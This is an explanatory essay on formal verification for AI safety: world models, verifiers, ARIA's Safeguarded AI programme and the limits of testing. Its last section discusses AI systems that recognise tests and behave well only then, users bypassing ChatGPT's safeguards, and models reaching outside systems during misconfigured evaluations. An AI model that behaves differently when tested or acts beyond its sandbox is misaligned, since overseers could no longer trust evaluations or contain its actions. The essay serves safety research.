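The delivery vehicle had one task, and engineers could list the few quantities that mattered for that task. A general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot or an agent that writes and runs software, has no fixed task, and many of its effects depend on what people do with its output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) nevertheless proposes giving advanced AI systems the kind of guarantees that control engineers seek for cars.

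### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In one proposal, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier calculates how well the system meets the specification in that model. The system itself can be a neural network that nobody understands.

Their formal definition starts with a policy $\pi$, which chooses actions on the basis of everything observed so far. For each state and action, the world model $m$ returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Each distribution describes chance. The set covers whatever nobody can assign a probability to, just as the highway model left the other driver's braking open. The specification $\psi$ turns a policy and a model into a number between 0 and 1, for example the probability of serious harm, and the verifier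 $V_\psi$ calculates or bounds that number. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range, such as

$$V_\psi(\pi, m) \subseteq [0,\ 10^{-6}]$$

This condition mentions only the policy and the model, so the guarantee, like a proof about a car, depends on the model covering the real system's behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues add a separate requirement that the model cover every future effect relevant to the specification, with conservative overestimates where feasible. This is the same inclusion, $R \subseteq M$, which the verifier can't check.

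They grade world models by how much safety each type would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
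| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models at Level 4 or 5, which seems generous. Prebet and colleagues' highway model is precise and easy to audit, but nobody has derived it from the physics of tyres, so Level 3 seems more accurate. One system can also combine models at different levels, such as a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

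A similar scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure at Level 9. A verifier's grade is independent of the simulator's, so a Level 9 proof about a Level 1 simulator applies only to that simulator.

As with the probabilistic models described earlier, small errors add up over long runs. If a model is wrong once in 10,000 steps, Dalrymple and colleagues' bound guarantees only about a 37% probability that a proved property will hold over 10,000 steps.

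### Can anyone write the model?

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that nobody can meet this requirement for the most serious AI threats. Proofs work on systems of symbols, but physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to express in symbols. Dickson illustrates what verification can do with the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used the tool PropCheck to show that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

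Threats that involve living things are harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that such proofs would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

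A strong guarantee doesn't always need a precise simulation, although these objections assume it does. The highway proof needed only a physical limit on the other driver's braking, not a model of the driver's mind. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model people in the same way, as a set of possible behaviours, and to verify safety for every behaviour in the set.

This works on a road because brakes and tyres limit what the other driver can do, but no comparable limit applies to what people do with information. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Most people who ask want to avoid an accident, but a model that allows every possible user includes one who wants to hurt somebody. If the specification forbids any harm, the chatbot has to refuse, much as the toy car with a control period of 10 s could hardly move. If the designer leaves that user out of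 the model, the chatbot can answer, but the proof then assumes that nobody who asks wants to hurt anyone, which is sometimes false.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Both points are fair, although an explicit assumption can still be wrong. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because a dangerous system only has to predict the results of the plan it chooses, whereas the verifier's model has to cover every harmful action the system might take.

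A better reply is to prove narrower claims. Dalrymple and colleagues list several modest goals, including computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI hardware that works only in a certain place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he attacks a much broader claim. The 2024 paper also makes a broad claim, since it proposes a system that would verify, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a bound. The narrower goal for synthesisers only requires a proof that the machine refuses every sequence on a list. This would be much easier to prove, but the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

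Even a narrow proof has to describe the machine actually in use. Dickson points out that a buyer cannot easily tell whether the synthesiser in the laboratory matches the one in the proof. The user of an online chatbot has nothing to inspect. VeriPhy's developers could examine their own robot, but in these cases the person relying on the proof may not trust the company that supplies it.

### What happened to the Safeguarded AI programme?

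Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched and directed until he became its technical adviser. It started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. According to Ammann's revised thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Doing so would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a verified layer between the AI system and the world.

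The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine British teams received funding to develop methods for quantitative safety guarantees. ARIA then changed direction twice, first cancelling a plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team and moving the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, Dalrymple explained that ordinary AI progress would probably soon provide many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop.

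ARIA later also cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications, although projects from the first phase continue. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the plan had assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that rapid progress had disproved this. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

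The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes how teams work in eight-week sprints so they can adjust their goals as AI improves. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October 2026 as the next deadline for proposals, with awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

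Neither the thesis nor the programme page reports a finished demonstration of a general-purpose AI system with a world model, a specification and a verifier. The most developed physical application on the page is in medicine supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 specialists, built mathematical models and begun work with industrial partners. Ammann cites HACMS, an older American military research programme, as evidence that verified software can withstand attack. Attackers failed to defeat the programme's verified components in sustained tests on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

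ARIA's new targets avoid the hardest modelling problems, though ARIA did not switch to them because anyone had shown world models to be impossible. A program consists of symbols with defined meanings, so a model of it can be much closer to the real thing than a model of a disease or an economy. Dickson also expects code verification to remain worthwhile, and Hatfield-Dodds supports it but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety.

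AI progress helps more with proofs than with their assumptions. Dickson accepted that AI would improve theorem proving but doubted that it would soon solve the problems of modelling and data. Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, people will have to concentrate on checking specifications and assumptions. Her plans include monitors that compare observations with the model at run time. For complex scientific models, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A climate model could be consistent and still omit something important about the climate.

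### World models that language models write

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could write the world models. A language model would write the world model as a program that people could read and audit, and the main difficulty would be making the program's predictions accurate. Researchers have tried this on a small scale with code world models, which are programs that a language model writes to describe the rules of a game or a machine. A planner then uses the program to calculate the consequences of possible moves and chooses the best one.

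Developers usually accept such a program if it correctly reproduces every step in a sample of recorded games. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, shows how this test can miss an important rule. If a rule comes into play in a random game with probability $r$, the game avoids it with probability $1-r$, and $N$ independent games all avoid it with probability

$$(1-r)^N$$

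In that case the recordings contain no trace of the rule, so the test cannot reject a program that omits it. If the omission costs the planner $c$ on average, the expected loss is

$$c\,(1-r)^N$$

The probability is exact for independent games. The product also requires that the cost be unrelated to whether the program passes, a condition he states in a later paper.

His main example is a board game with an extra tie-breaking rule, which decides 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A test of 20 random games has a 60% chance of including no game that the rule decides, and a test of 100 games has an 8% chance, so a program without the rule can get a perfect score. Such a program is right about at least 98% of the positions that a planner using it considers. Yet over 4,800 games that planner scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for an equally strong planner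 with the full rules. Multiplying this difference of 0.091 by the chance that the test misses the rule gives an expected loss of about 0.055 after a 20-game test and 0.007 after a 100-game test.

Aguilar Martín also built a game called Beacon in which players must infer hidden information. A program with a faulty method for inferring it passed all 8,156 checks in a test of 2,000 random games, then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the 2,000 games with one played by a trusted planner exposed the fault. This supports testing a model in the situations that competent play reaches, as the highway verifier's searches did. In practice, though, engineers who already had a trusted planner might not need the new program.

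### A wall that the recordings missed

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows that the same thing can happen with physical motion, using a simulated cart. The cart can earn a small reward on the left or a large one on the right, but a wall blocks the way to the large one. One model omits the wall but is otherwise exact. A planner that uses this model drives the cart right in every run and keeps it pressed against the wall, while a planner with the correct model drives it left.

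The chance that random driving touches the wall depends on how far away the wall is. At the nearest position it is 31.7% per run, so a test of ten runs has only about a 2% chance of never touching the wall. At the farthest position it is 0.24% per run, so a test of 100 runs has a 79% chance of never touching it, and a test of 1,000 runs still has a 9% chance. The planner does equally badly at every distance because its plans target the wall. In one analysis, only about 2% of the planner's queries to the model fell in the region where the test provably detects this kind of error.

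Earlier, a narrow strip of ice caused the same problem for simulation-gap functions. Aguilar Martín proves how much space an error must occupy if predictions change only gradually. If two models differ by $\eta$ at one point, and neither prediction changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, they differ by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ everywhere within a distance of

$$\frac{\eta-\varepsilon}{2L}$$

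For example, if $L = 2$ and the tolerance is 10 cm, a 50 cm error stays above the tolerance for at least 10 cm in every direction, so a fine enough grid of tests will find it. A wall stops the cart abruptly, so no finite $L$ applies, and the region containing the error can be arbitrarily small.

When the recordings did include contact with the obstacle, language models of the GPT-5 generation often worked out the missing rule. They wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts for the cart's wall and a similar stop on a pendulum, but in none of 156 attempts for obstacles that cover an area, such as a disc on a plane. For those obstacles, they most often wrote a rule with a single straight boundary. In one version of the experiment, a three-line program that fitted a circle to the data located the disc every time, so the data contained enough information. More capable models may do better at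 this. They cannot improve on $(1-r)^N$, because no learner can recover a rule from recordings that contain no trace of it, although it might guess the rule from other knowledge.

A language model has a much easier task when it receives complete rules. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares six world models in two symbolic domains. The verified program, written from the rules, predicted every step exactly, even far outside the range of the other models' training data. The others each learned from 10,000 recorded steps and got no predictions exactly right that far out. The comparison favours code where someone already knows the rules, as with a game or a communications protocol, but nobody knows the rules for most of society.

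*Tycho* (2026) describes an agent that has to learn the rules of video games while playing them. It writes a program, checks that the program reproduces everything observed so far, and uses it to plan. The paper states that this establishes only that a plan is consistent with the program, not that unobserved steps will follow the program. The agent therefore follows a plan only while the screen matches the prediction, which works like a runtime monitor. A mismatch usually wastes a few moves in a game, but in the physical world it may be detected too late, as it was for the toy car with the slow control cycle.

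### Tests that differ from real use

Without a world model, developers of general-purpose AI systems rely mainly on tests before release. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release.

A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that tests alone can hardly rule this out, because they assume that real inputs resemble the test inputs. Suppose a system fails in 5% of the situations it takes to be real but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which it does 999 times out of 1,000. A test then reveals a failure with probability 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005. By the formula above, 3,000 tests would reveal no failures about 86% of the time. Anyone who ignored the possibility that the system recognises tests would then conclude with 95%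 confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, when it is about 5% in real use. Random driving rarely reached the omitted wall because of where it stood, whereas here the system's own behaviour makes a common failure rare in tests. Making the tests harder to recognise would therefore help much more than doubling their number.

A test environment can also differ from what its designers believe it to be. Anadolu Agency reported that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluations were misconfigured, so actions that should have stayed inside a test affected systems outside it.

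Both problems concern the validity of tests, and neither refutes a formal proof. If a failure appears only outside a test, the test did not represent real use. In the misconfigured evaluation, the designers were wrong about what the system could reach, much as the highway networks' developers were wrong about what "brake" would do.

Isolation is much better suited to formal proof than harmlessness is, because it is a property of software and hardware. Containing AI agents is one aim of ARIA's new projects. A proof of isolation would still assume that the running system matches the verified configuration and has no network connections missing from the formal model.
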